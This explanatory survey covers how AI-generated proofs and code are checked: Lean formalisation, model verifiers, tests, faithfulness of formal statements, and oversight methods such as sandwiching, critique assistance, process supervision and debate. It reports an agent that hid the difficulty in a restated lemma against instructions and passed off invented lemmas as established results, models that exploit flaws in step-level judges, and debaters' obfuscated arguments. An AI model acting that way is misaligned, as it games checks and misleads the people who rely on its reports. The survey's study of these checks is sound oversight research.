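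On 350 olympiad-style problems with proofs by the older model GPT-4o, FaithSieve correctly identified the first wrong step, or correctly found none, 81.4 percent of the time. GPT-5.4, the model FaithSieve uses, scored 72.3 percent when it only read the proofs. When the researchers loosened the faithfulness condition, FaithSieve's score fell to 70.9 percent, so Lean results that didn't clearly bear on the proof cancelled the whole benefit of using Lean. When they stopped splitting the proofs into small steps, the score fell to 60.9 percent.

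The faithfulness check is itself quite weak. Two experts reviewed 135 of its decisions and found that it had accepted 105 of 115 faithful statements, but also 13 of 20 unfaithful ones. About 89 percent of the accepted statements were faithful, compared with 85 percent of all the statements reviewed. It is unclear why a check this weak makes so much difference. Twenty unfaithful statements may be too few to judge it by, and loosening the condition also admitted results for which the checker's decision was uncertain.

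### Checks that don't rely on a model's opinion

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) adds mechanical checks to the model's reading. Mei and Douglas are translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a large American reference work, into Lean. Each statement goes through up to three kinds of check, and failing any of them blocks automatic acceptance.

The semantic check has two parts. One model compares the Lean statement directly with the source. Another translates the Lean back into English, without seeing the comments, and a judge compares the result with the source. The comments are hidden because they describe what the code is supposed to mean, and the translator could copy them instead of translating the code.

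In the numerical check, a program evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points. This check can't handle every kind of statement, and it can miss an equation that fails only at a few isolated points. The vacuity check looks for empty theorems by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary one and testing whether the same proof still works. If it does, the assumptions probably contradict each other.

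One theorem that the vacuity check caught was about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, the points where that function equals zero. The source lists them by distance from the origin, but the Lean version assumed a list in which their real parts kept increasing. No such list exists, because the function has zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so whichever zero came first, another would have a smaller real part. The assumptions were therefore contradictory, but the proof compiled and every model that judged the translation had called it faithful.

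The numerical check caught a different kind of problem, in which the formal statement matched the source but the source's claim was false. According to the source, the error of an approximation for certain functions is at most $C|z|^{m+1}$ for some constant $C$. For the exponential function with $m=1$, the error is exactly $|z|$, so $C$ would have to be at least $1/|z|$, which grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero.

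The table compares the full set of checks with a single reading of each pair by GPT-5.5. The first collection comes from the authors' own project, and the other two contain university-level mathematics whose translations other researchers had labelled correct or incorrect.

| Collection | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 alone | Wrong among accepted, all checks | Correct but flagged, GPT-5.5 alone | Correct but flagged, all checks |
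|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Beyond Compilation | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

Rejecting a statement on a single objection means rejecting some correct ones, as with pessimistic verification of prose proofs. The apparent rate of these false rejections is high in Beyond Compilation, but much of it comes from wrong labels. When experts reviewed the flagged statements that the dataset labeled correct, they found 61 defects and 35 false alarms. Most of the defects were errors in the source. In ProofNet, however, 19 of these flags were false alarms and two were real.

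In Beyond Compilation, the semantic check alone flagged 101 of the statements labelled incorrect, and adding the mechanical checks raised this to 102. The mechanical checks helped much more with false claims that everyone had overlooked. This suggests using a model to compare the two texts and a calculation to test whether the claim is true, since these methods tend to catch different mistakes.

Mei and Douglas also examined 617 pairs of prose and Lean statements from six research projects. Experts confirmed 205 defects, 184 of them in the translation. A mismatch doesn't always make a theorem useless, since the Lean version may be correct but differ from the prose. Still, a rate of about one defect for every three statements suggests that the statement is not the easy part. It is shorter than the proof, but the reader has to notice what is missing without a failed step to show where the problem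 is.

### Confirming what a program should do

Programmers also need a statement that a user can check, but many users of coding tools can't read code. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal language that looks like English. The researchers built a system called Astrogator for Ansible, a language for setting up remote computers.

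A request to copy a file from one place to another could mean copying it within the remote computer, sending it there or fetching it from there. All six models tested interpreted the request as sending the file. In the formal language, the user would see something like "copy file from remote /path/a to remote /path/b" and could confirm or correct it. Without running the program, Astrogator then works out how it would change the computer's files, users and software, and compares these changes with the confirmed request.

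The researchers tested Astrogator on 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, of which only 334 were correct. It accepted 277 of the correct programs, or 83 percent, and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones, or 92 percent. Because so few of the programs were correct, about a fifth of those it accepted were wrong. If 80 percent had been correct and the error rates were the same, only about 2 percent of the accepted programs would have been wrong.

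Most of the 70 false accepts depended on an assumption. In the largest group, the program copied a file from the wrong computer, which works only if the file there has the right contents. Astrogator can list such assumptions for the user to review, but the test accepted the programs without this step. Seven others resembled the empty-list cheat. The request was to create a file if it didn't exist, or to restart the computer if necessary, but the programs did so every time. The formal request didn't rule this out. Another program was accepted because the researchers' model of the machine was wrong. They had based it on their reading of an Ansible command's documentation, but the command behaved differently.

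Councilman and colleagues wrote the formal requests by hand, and no users took part in the test. The test shows that the verifier can distinguish many good programs from bad ones when given the right request, but not that users would notice a wrong request or a doubtful assumption.

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, start from the finished code. Their system translates Python into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so the description is less likely to hide a mistake than a model's summary. A model compares the description with the original request and highlights suspicious lines. The user can accept a suggested change, keep the line or explain what they wanted. Once the user approves the description, a tool called a bounded model checker tests the code against properties taken from it. The tool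 explores every way the program can run up to a set limit and, if a property fails, produces an input that causes the failure.

Before building this, the researchers studied 191 bugs from one model and 203 from another. They judged that a reader could recognise 156 of the first group and 169 of the second from the English description. The rest mostly involved details of Python. These counts probably overstate how many bugs ordinary users would recognise, because the two judges were experienced programmers who had also seen the failing tests and error messages.

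Yuan and colleagues report that their method raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt from 28.7–73.2 percent to 65.4–93.5 percent, depending on the setting. They also report that it gave users a better balance of time and correctness than three other methods that involve a person. These are large gains, but a model still chooses which lines the user looks at. The user may miss a mistake on a line it doesn't highlight, just as they may miss one in LeanSide's green steps.

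### Software without a specification

Critics of formal verification often object that most software has no agreed specification to verify. People ask for a booking page or a report, then decide what they want after seeing the result. The bug study supports this objection. Underspecified requests caused 43.6 to 46.7 percent of the bugs that readers could recognise in English, for instance when a model silently dropped records that the user expected to keep. A proof that the code satisfied the request would not have helped, because the user hadn't mentioned the records.

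One reply is that a specification can be useful without being complete. A company may not be able to say everything its booking page should do, but it can require that the page never sells the same seat twice. An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification, so nobody has to describe what the code is for. LLVM contributors use the original code this way when they check changes with Alive2.

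Another reply is that writing the specification makes people decide what they want. The ambiguity in the request to copy a file has to be resolved whether or not anyone verifies the program, and without a formal specification the model resolves it. Similarly, some LeanSide users turned vague ideas into precise steps after seeing how the system had interpreted them.

These replies work best where the possible requests are limited and somebody is willing to describe them. Councilman and colleagues had to describe Ansible's commands and record facts such as package names by hand. They doubt that a language close to English could cover a general-purpose language like Python without restricting what users can ask for or filling up with technical detail. It may be practical to prove that a booking page never sells the same seat twice, but a person still has to try the page and decide whether it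 is any good.

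## The kinds of check compared on the same claims

The studies so far tested each kind of check on different material, so their error rates are hard to compare. Putting one program through all the checks makes their differences easier to see. Binary search is a good candidate because a bug in it went undetected for about two decades despite careful reading, a proof and ordinary tests.

### One line of binary search

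Binary search finds a number in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that can't contain the number, and repeating with what is left. Two positions, `low` and `high`, mark the ends of the part still to search. In Java, the usual line for finding the middle is

```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

An `int` in Java can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If `low` is 1.5 billion and `high` is 1.6 billion, the middle is 1.55 billion, which fits, but the sum of 3.1 billion is too large. The sum wraps round to about −1.19 billion, and half of that is about −597 million. That isn't a valid array position, so Java stops with an error, and a C program may behave unpredictably.

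Joshua Bloch wrote this line for Java's standard library, and the bug was there for about nine years before it broke somebody's program (Bloch 2006, *Extra, Extra*). Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* contained the same bug, in a version that Bentley had proved correct and then tested. Bentley had to reason by hand because there was "still little more than talk about automated verification systems", according to O'Reilly's *Column 4*, an excerpt from the book's second edition.

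People disagree about whether Bentley made a mistake. Bloch says that Bentley's description of the line as taking an average fails for large numbers. Word Aligned's *Stop the clock, squash the bug* (2008) calls this unfair, because Bentley was analysing pseudocode and set an exercise about the effect of word size. Meyer's *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* quotes a 1983 passage in which Bentley admits that his proof doesn't rule out "word overflow". Word Aligned seems right about the proof, and Bloch seems right about the Java. The same line is correct in Python, whose integers have no fixed limit, so a proper check of it has to take the language into account.

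A person reading the line is likely to accept it, because it looks like the ordinary formula for an average. Bloch was present when Bentley asked new doctoral students to write a binary search and then analyzed one of their broken attempts, but he still wrote the overflow bug years later. A reader who has heard of the bug will spot it at once, and knowing about it helps more than reading slowly.

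A current model verifier would probably flag the line, since people have written about this bug for twenty years and models learn from that writing. Flagging it would be weak evidence that the model can find a similar bug nobody has described. The model might also falsely reject a Python version by raising the same objection.

Ordinary tests would pass, however many were run, because the bug appears only in arrays of about a billion elements or more. A billion 32-bit integers take up four gigabytes, and few people write tests that large. But a big enough array triggers the bug easily. In an array of 1.6 billion elements, a search for anything in the upper half sets `low` to 800 million after one step. The next sum is about 2.4 billion, so the search fails on its second step. A tester who suspected overflow could also try the midpoint line alone with two large numbers, which needs hardly any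 memory.

A formal proof over unbounded integers would succeed. It would rely on an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass. Here the invariant is that if the number is in the array, it lies between `low` and `high`. To show that each pass preserves the invariant and reads only inside the array, the prover needs `mid` to lie between `low` and `high`, which follows from ordinary arithmetic. The theorem is true and applies to Python, but using it to approve the Java version would be a false accept.

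A proof over 32-bit integers would get stuck at the addition. The prover now has to show that `low + high` is at most 2,147,483,647, and nothing in the program implies that. The programmer could add a condition that the array has at most 2³⁰ elements, which makes the old line safe and puts its limit in writing. Or the programmer could use Bloch's repair:

```java
int mid = low + (high - low) / 2;
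```

Since `low` is never negative and never greater than `high` at this point, `high - low` is between 0 and `high`. Adding half of it to `low` can't give a number above `high`, so every step stays within the limit. Meyer describes how AutoProof, an automatic prover for the language Eiffel, verifies a binary search with this repair.

Languages also handle overflow differently, so a proof over machine integers can still rest on a wrong assumption. Bloch's original repair for C relied on the sum of two signed integers wrapping round when it overflowed. In 2008 Antoine Trux pointed out to him that the C standard leaves the result undefined, which made the repair unreliable. A prover that assumed wrapping could have accepted it. Bloch concludes that a program must be tested even if it has been proved correct.

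### What a second check adds

The reader, the ordinary tests and the proof over unbounded integers can all miss the overflow because all three depend on the assumption that the numbers stay small enough. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the numbers will stay that small, though someone who had used all three might feel very safe.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are right, and a check passes 95 percent of the right ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones. The check passes 190 right outputs and 80 wrong ones, so about 70 percent of the outputs it passes are right. The table shows the results of putting those 270 outputs through a second check with the same error rates.

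| Second check (illustrative figures) | Right outputs left | Wrong outputs left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 80 | 70% |
| Makes unrelated errors | 180.5 | 8 | 96% |
| Passes half of the wrong outputs that the first check passed | 180.5 | 40 | 82% |
| Makes exactly the same errors | 190 | 80 | 70% |

These second checks would look the same if each were tested separately on all 1,000 outputs, because each could pass 10 percent of all the wrong ones. They differ only on the 80 wrong outputs that got past the first check. The best way to judge a second check is therefore to test it on mistakes that the first is known to miss.

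When the errors are unrelated, there is a quick way to do the calculation. If $p$ is the share of outputs that are right, $a$ the rate of false accepts and $r$ the rate of false rejects, the odds that an output is right after it passes $k$ checks are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{1-r}{a}\right)^k$$

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 4, and each check multiplies them by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. After two checks they are about 22.6 to 1, or the 96 percent in the table. Each check also rejects some correct outputs, so about 10 percent of them are lost after two checks and 14 percent after three.

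Only 6.5 percent of Aletheia's graded answers were both correct and to the point, which is lower than the hypothetical starting rate of 20 percent. If only 6.5 percent of answers were right to begin with, about 40 percent of those that passed the hypothetical check would be right.

The easiest second check is usually another run of the same model. *What Mathematicians Teach Us About Balancing Openness and Rigor in AI Harnesses*, a commentary on a protocol by the computer scientist Chao Xu, argues that this shouldn't count as independent review. In Xu's protocol, one agent looks for flaws in a proof, and then a fresh agent tries to rebuild the proof from only the statement and the key ideas. To be labeled "independently audited", the proof must also go to a human expert or a model from a different family. The commentary doesn't measure how often models share mistakes, and it warns that different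 models can agree on something false. But the rule is sensible, given the last row of the table.

Moving a proof from prose into a formal language may help more than having a different model check it. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) use one agent to write a prose proof and another to check it. Both normally run on GPT-5.4, so they may well miss the same errors. A further agent then writes the proof in Lean, where it is checked by a kernel that has nothing in common with GPT-5.4. The researchers used this method to settle a question in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. They point out that someone still has to check the main statement and its definitions.

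### A perfect kernel and some wrong statements

That remaining check matters even if the kernel never makes a mistake. A misstated problem is often easier than the real one, as with the sorting specification that an empty list satisfied, so misstated problems can make up a larger share of the theorems proved than of the statements attempted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 formal statements don't mean what people intended. If a prover proves 5 percent of the faithful statements and 50 percent of the unfaithful ones, it produces 45 intended theorems and 50 unintended ones.

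In this example, checking the proofs again with another kernel wouldn't change the numbers, since all 95 proofs are valid. If a person read the 95 statements and caught nine tenths of the unfaithful ones, 45 faithful statements and 5 unfaithful ones would remain, raising the faithful share from 47 to 90 percent.

A complete Lean proof closes only part of the gap between the answers Aletheia offered and the few that were meaningfully correct, although *LeanMarathon* (2026) says it closes the gap. Lean would have rejected the 137 fundamentally flawed answers. But if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings as the 50 correct answers to unintended questions, Lean could have accepted those 50 along with the 13 meaningfully correct ones, and only about a fifth of the accepted answers would have been meaningful.

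### A counterexample that mathematicians read

Three cases from 2026 relied on different combinations of these checks. In the unit-distance problem, Erdős believed that among $n$ points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can't grow much faster than $n$. OpenAI's model found arrangements in which this number grows at least as fast as $n^{1+\varepsilon}$, for some fixed positive $\varepsilon$. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which $\varepsilon$ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. For $n^\varepsilon$ to reach even 2, $n$ would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, so nobody can test the result by plotting points and counting, and verification depends entirely on the proof.

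OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* says that a group of external mathematicians checked the proof. Korbonits (2026), in *Who Verifies the Verifier*, describes nine experts who read a hundred-page argument over a weekend and put their names on it. The mathematicians' own remarks suggest that the checking was less uniform, so the nine names do not represent nine independent checks. Daniel Litt says OpenAI staff asked him to check the proof because he knew some of the number theory, and that it didn't take him long to be convinced. Timothy Gowers says he doesn't have the background to assess it in detail. He had misunderstood a video call about the result and spent an evening believing the model had proved the conjecture rather than disproved it.

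The paper itself is better evidence than the names. Its proof takes a few pages and differs in substance from the model's. Following an idea of Will Sawin's, it builds the points using a single suitable prime number, where the model's proof needed many. The new proof could therefore stand even if the model's had contained an error. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI solicited the paper. This is a reason for some caution about the authors' praise, but it matters less for the proof, which any number theorist can check.

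Victor Wang, a co-author, thinks the proof was easier to verify because it was short, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the result doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Those failures are needed to work out the starting share in the calculation above, which nobody can estimate from a single success. She also objects that the model's paper doesn't properly credit closely related earlier work, a fault Lean can't detect.

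In late May, Korbonits wrote that nobody had formalised the proof and that Lean's library had no mature support for the number theory the proof uses. Boris Alexeev announced his complete Lean version less than a month later.

### A search that started from Lean statements

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, worked in Lean from the start. They ran Google DeepMind's agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems from a public repository. A language model drafts a proof, Lean reports the errors, and the model revises the draft, for up to 3,000 episodes of several turns each. The agent may edit only marked parts of the file, and a validator checks that the agent hasn't changed the theorem.

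The agent solved nine problems at a reported few hundred dollars per problem. It attempted 39 problems for every one it solved, so if failures cost about as much as successes, each solution cost about 39 times as much. The nine are statements from only seven numbered problems, and two are variants of the main question. Lean can't be used to decide whether a variant should count as a solved Erdős problem.

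Experts checked whether a statement was faithful only after the agent had proved it, so they had to read nine statements instead of 353. They could skip the rest because an unproved statement misleads nobody. But misstated problems tend to be easier, so one would expect to find most of the mistakes among the proved statements.

Two of the nine, Problems 125 and 741(i), did need correcting because they said only "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it, but that share can keep rising and falling as one counts higher, so mathematicians distinguish a lower and an upper density. After the agent found proofs for one reading of the word, the wording was changed to "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other, and the agent solved the corrected versions too. It also solved a problem from Ben Green's list for functions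 with real values, and Green then explained that he had meant complex values. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it worked.

Lean was also useful when the agent failed. In some unsuccessful attempts, the agent moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem, and it kept doing this even when told not to. In others, it relied on lemmas it had invented but called established results. A reader of a prose proof might accept an invented citation, so QED has a separate check for such citations. In Lean, these lemmas stay marked with `sorry`, so the agent could not present the proof as finished.

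The team also tried 492 open questions from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, for which Gemini wrote the formal statements. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. People then reviewed the results and confirmed that 44 were correctly stated and previously unproven.

Checking that last point requires a literature search. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes several Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved and Aristotle formalised. One of them, problem 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

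### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 research manuscripts written by an internal model. Nine mathematicians could hardly rewrite them all. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 22 of the 121 problems in theoretical computer science lacked a complete Lean proof, which leaves 99 that had one. Their system, using models from DeepSeek, has since completed proofs for three of the 22.

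These three proofs differ in how much they confirm. One of the problems concerns matrices "in every positive characteristic", meaning number systems where adding 1 to itself some prime number of times gives 0. Chen and colleagues instead verified a theorem about characteristic zero, where this never happens, as with ordinary fractions. They explain the change, but their summary still counts the task as complete. A reader who saw only that Lean had verified the result could easily believe that the proof covered the claim in the title.

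The other two are closer to the original claims. One is a bound on properties of random hypergraphs. OpenAI's version had left a lemma unfinished, and the new proof required 27 auxiliary results. The third problem involves adding random conditions to a logical formula until nothing can satisfy them all, and the goal is to determine how much the number of conditions needed varies. Its Lean proof required 108 auxiliary results and covers the upper bound, while the matching lower bound comes from an earlier theorem.

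Because a different team used different models, these proofs are more independent than another run of OpenAI's system would have been. But they build on OpenAI's definitions and lemmas, so a mistake in a definition could carry over.

Somebody still has to read the statements of the 99 results that have complete Lean proofs. Chen and colleagues tested their system's translations into Lean on 143 theorems from recent computer science papers. Depending on the model, 97 or 99 percent of the translations compiled, but GPT-6.1 Sol judged only 57 or 62 percent of them to be faithful. Roughly 40 percent of the statements that compiled had apparently changed the meaning, though the judge may have made mistakes and OpenAI's model may translate much better than this.

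The unit-distance result is probably the best supported of the three cases, because mathematicians and Lean have both checked it and are unlikely to have made the same mistake. The nine DeepMind proofs are almost as well supported, since experts read the few statements that mattered. The manuscripts need to be judged one at a time, and comparing each one's Lean theorem with its title is a good first step.

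### Guarantees, failures, costs and records

The checks also differ in how easily someone else can repeat them. An expert's approval can't be rerun, though another expert can repeat the work from a rewritten proof. A Lean file is easy to recheck but can be very long. *LeanMarathon* formalised results from two papers on Erdős problems in 27,093 lines of Lean. But a person mainly needs to read the target statements, which the researchers supplied in a separate file, and the definitions behind them.

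| Check | What acceptance guarantees | Typical failure | Cost | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads the code or proof | Nothing for certain, but a competent reader found it convincing | Sharing the author's assumptions, as with the midpoint | Expert time, which grows with length | Often just a name, sometimes a review or a new proof |
| A model verifier | Nothing for certain, but the model raised no objection | Missing what the model that wrote the output also missed | Computing time, more with repeated runs | A report, which may describe faults that aren't there |
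| Tests | The right result on the inputs tried | An input nobody tried, such as a billion-element array | Low to rerun, higher to design well | Tests that anyone can run again |
| Formal proof over idealised objects | The statement is true of those objects | The real machine behaves differently | A few hundred dollars per problem in DeepMind's search, before counting failures | A file that a kernel can recheck |
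| Formal proof over machine integers | The program meets its specification if the language behaves as assumed | A missing requirement, or a wrong assumption about the language | Extra proof work for every operation that might overflow | A recheckable proof with its limits written down |
| A person reads the formal statement | Nothing for certain, but a reader thought it matched the claim | A misread definition or an unnoticed missing condition | Usually less than reading the proof, but it takes knowledge of the subject and the language | Little, unless the reader writes down what they compared |

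## Research frameworks that cover human, informal and formal checks

Almost every check described so far needs a person to judge something, whether a line of code, a step in a proof or a formal statement. Models now produce more than competent people can read, and some of it is too hard for users to judge. AI safety researchers have worked on this problem for years, partly because developers train models on human judgements, so a model can learn to repeat a reviewer's mistake. They have proposed several frameworks, which differ mainly in what a person still has to judge.

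### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI outputs that people cannot reliably judge without help. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz says the goal for programmers is for people's ability to verify code to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

Methods for supervising AI models when people can't judge the outputs are hard to test, because nobody can tell whether the supervision worked. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, get around this with "sandwiching", a design Cotra proposed in 2021. The researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants use the model to do the task as well as they can, without help from the experts,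 and stop when they are confident in the results. The experts then grade the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model, and clinicians could then judge the advice.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used multiple-choice questions, with an answer key in place of experts. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Others came from QuALITY and were about a story of about 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. Participants could chat with an assistant that often made mistakes.

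| Percent correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The model is long out of date, but the participants' methods are still useful. On the exam questions, some of them restarted the chat and asked about each option separately, to see whether the model's answers contradicted each other. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the text. Looking up the quotation is the better check because it compares the model's output with a text the model didn't write.

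Help from the model also made people overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent, while accuracy rose only from 57 to 75 percent. When the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right 81 percent of the time.

The results only apply to people who know less than the model. Each task had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each because that person far outscored the others when working alone. The exclusions fit the design, but those two people scored 84 and 89 percent without help, higher than the average participant scored with it.

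Sandwiching assumes that if a method works while experts can still catch the mistakes, it will also work when they can't. The experiment was easier than checking work whose mistakes experts can't catch, because participants saw the right answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked.

Later studies have applied the idea to tasks closer to ordinary use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) considers "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and leave the code to a model. The participant has an intention but can't fully state it or check the result. The aim is for the model to produce something close to what it would produce under an expert's supervision. This tests validation as well as verification, because part of the criterion exists only in the participant's head.

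*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks that are beyond any single expert. It uses "complementary labels", which rule out a wrong answer without giving the right one. For instance, a heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but able to rule out heart failure. A user can still estimate how often a model is wrong from such labels. Suppose each question has four options and experts rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model's answer is wrong, the experts have a one in three chance of ruling it out. So if they rule out 10 percent of the model's answers, about 30 percent of all its answers are wrong. The user then knows the model's approximate overall accuracy, but not which of the remaining answers to reject.

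### Critique assistance

A person who can't judge a whole output may still be able to judge a claim that something is wrong with it. In critique assistance, a model looks for flaws and the person decides which are real.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a model's critiques help reviewers find flaws in summaries of short texts. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writer had planted. Reviewers who saw eight critiques from a model found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for reviewers working alone. Reviewers who accepted every suggestion would also appear to find more flaws, so the researchers asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge the reviewers' critiques. The writers considered 71 percent valid when reviewers had the model's help and 73 percent when they did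 not, which suggests that the reviewers were not just accepting everything.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the method to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder `/safedir`. Its code checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that this is unsafe because someone could give another folder a similar name. A file in `/safedir-old` would pass the check. A programmer might not think of this alone but can confirm it in seconds.

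To measure how many bugs CriticGPT caught, contractors planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each one. Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the Python libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

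CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so human judgement improved the results. The tests used short pieces of code, but McAleese and colleagues warn that bugs in real-world code can be spread across many lines.

OpenAI has since deployed a successor that can read the whole codebase and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments. This shows that they find many of the comments worth acting on, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

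Critique assistance assumes that a model can explain the flaws it detects. Saunders and colleagues tested this by comparing how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well its critiques could be used to do so. Larger models wrote better critiques, but there was no clear sign that the gap between the two was narrowing. People can also find it hard to explain their judgments. Almost anyone can tell a photo of a cat from one of a dog, for example, but it is hard to say exactly how. If a model detects a flaw but can't or doesn't explain it, the reviewer gets no warning.

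### Process supervision

Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, whereas outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. Researchers compare the two to see which produces a more reliable model for judging reasoning. People label steps while this model is being trained, so someone who later uses a solution may never see a human judgment of it.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 800,000 labels on individual lines of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. A labeller marked each line as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. In one problem, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The model's solution calls the numerator x, writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and gets 5x = 6x − 14. When a solution was wrong, they used the labels only up to the first mistake.

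A model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is right, and multiplies the probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps, each 95 percent likely to be right, scores about 0.60. The researchers had another model write many solutions to each problem and picked the highest-scoring one. On 500 problems from a standard collection, 78.2 percent of the chosen solutions had the right final answer. On newer exam questions, the figure was 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for a scoring model trained only on outcomes and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

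The two judges were trained on different solutions, so this comparison wasn't quite fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller judges on identical solutions, labelled by the large step-level judge instead of by humans, and process supervision still did better.

People don't necessarily have to label the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) points out that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so the answer is good evidence about the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to train a model that checks each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only the prediction, but the model learns to check the steps carefully because doing so makes its prediction more accurate. With only about 3,200 labelled solutions, a small model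 scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, and beat every trained step-level judge in the comparison.

The method in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also learns to judge steps from outcomes alone, but it still does worse than judges trained on human labels. The two papers use different methods, so both results may be right. Together they suggest that human labels on steps are useful but no longer essential in mathematics.

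Process supervision assumes that each step can be judged more or less on its own. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) leaves open whether the method will work outside mathematics, in fields such as medicine and law. It may not, because a doctor can reach the right diagnosis by bad reasoning, and two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a step is wrong. Another risk, according to *VeriGate* (2026), is that models trained to score well with a step-level judge can exploit its flaws without reasoning any better. DeepSeekMath-V2's trained verifier is open to the same risk.

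### Debate

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides which answer is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping it would let a judge settle questions too hard to answer directly.

For example, suppose two models give different totals for the same 1,024 numbers. The judge asks each model for the totals of the first half and the second half. If each model's halves add up to its own total, their answers must differ for at least one half, so the judge picks that half and repeats the question. After ten rounds, their answers differ on a single number, which the judge can look up.

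Few real disagreements divide this neatly. A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and tangled that an honest opponent can't point to the mistake. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and several have proposed versions of debate that should reduce the problem.

Early experiments on debate had mixed results, according to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see everything, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the early gains may therefore have come from giving the judge new information.

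Carro and colleagues tested debate on people without giving the debaters a hidden text. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one of the statements. Accuracy there went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

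These results are encouraging but modest, since guessing would be right half the time and people who had read a debate did only somewhat better. They also started lower than people in the consultancy condition, which left them more room to improve. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but their statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0).

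Model judges did not reliably benefit. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the fall could be due to chance. This matters because developers would like to use models as judges when there aren't enough human judges.

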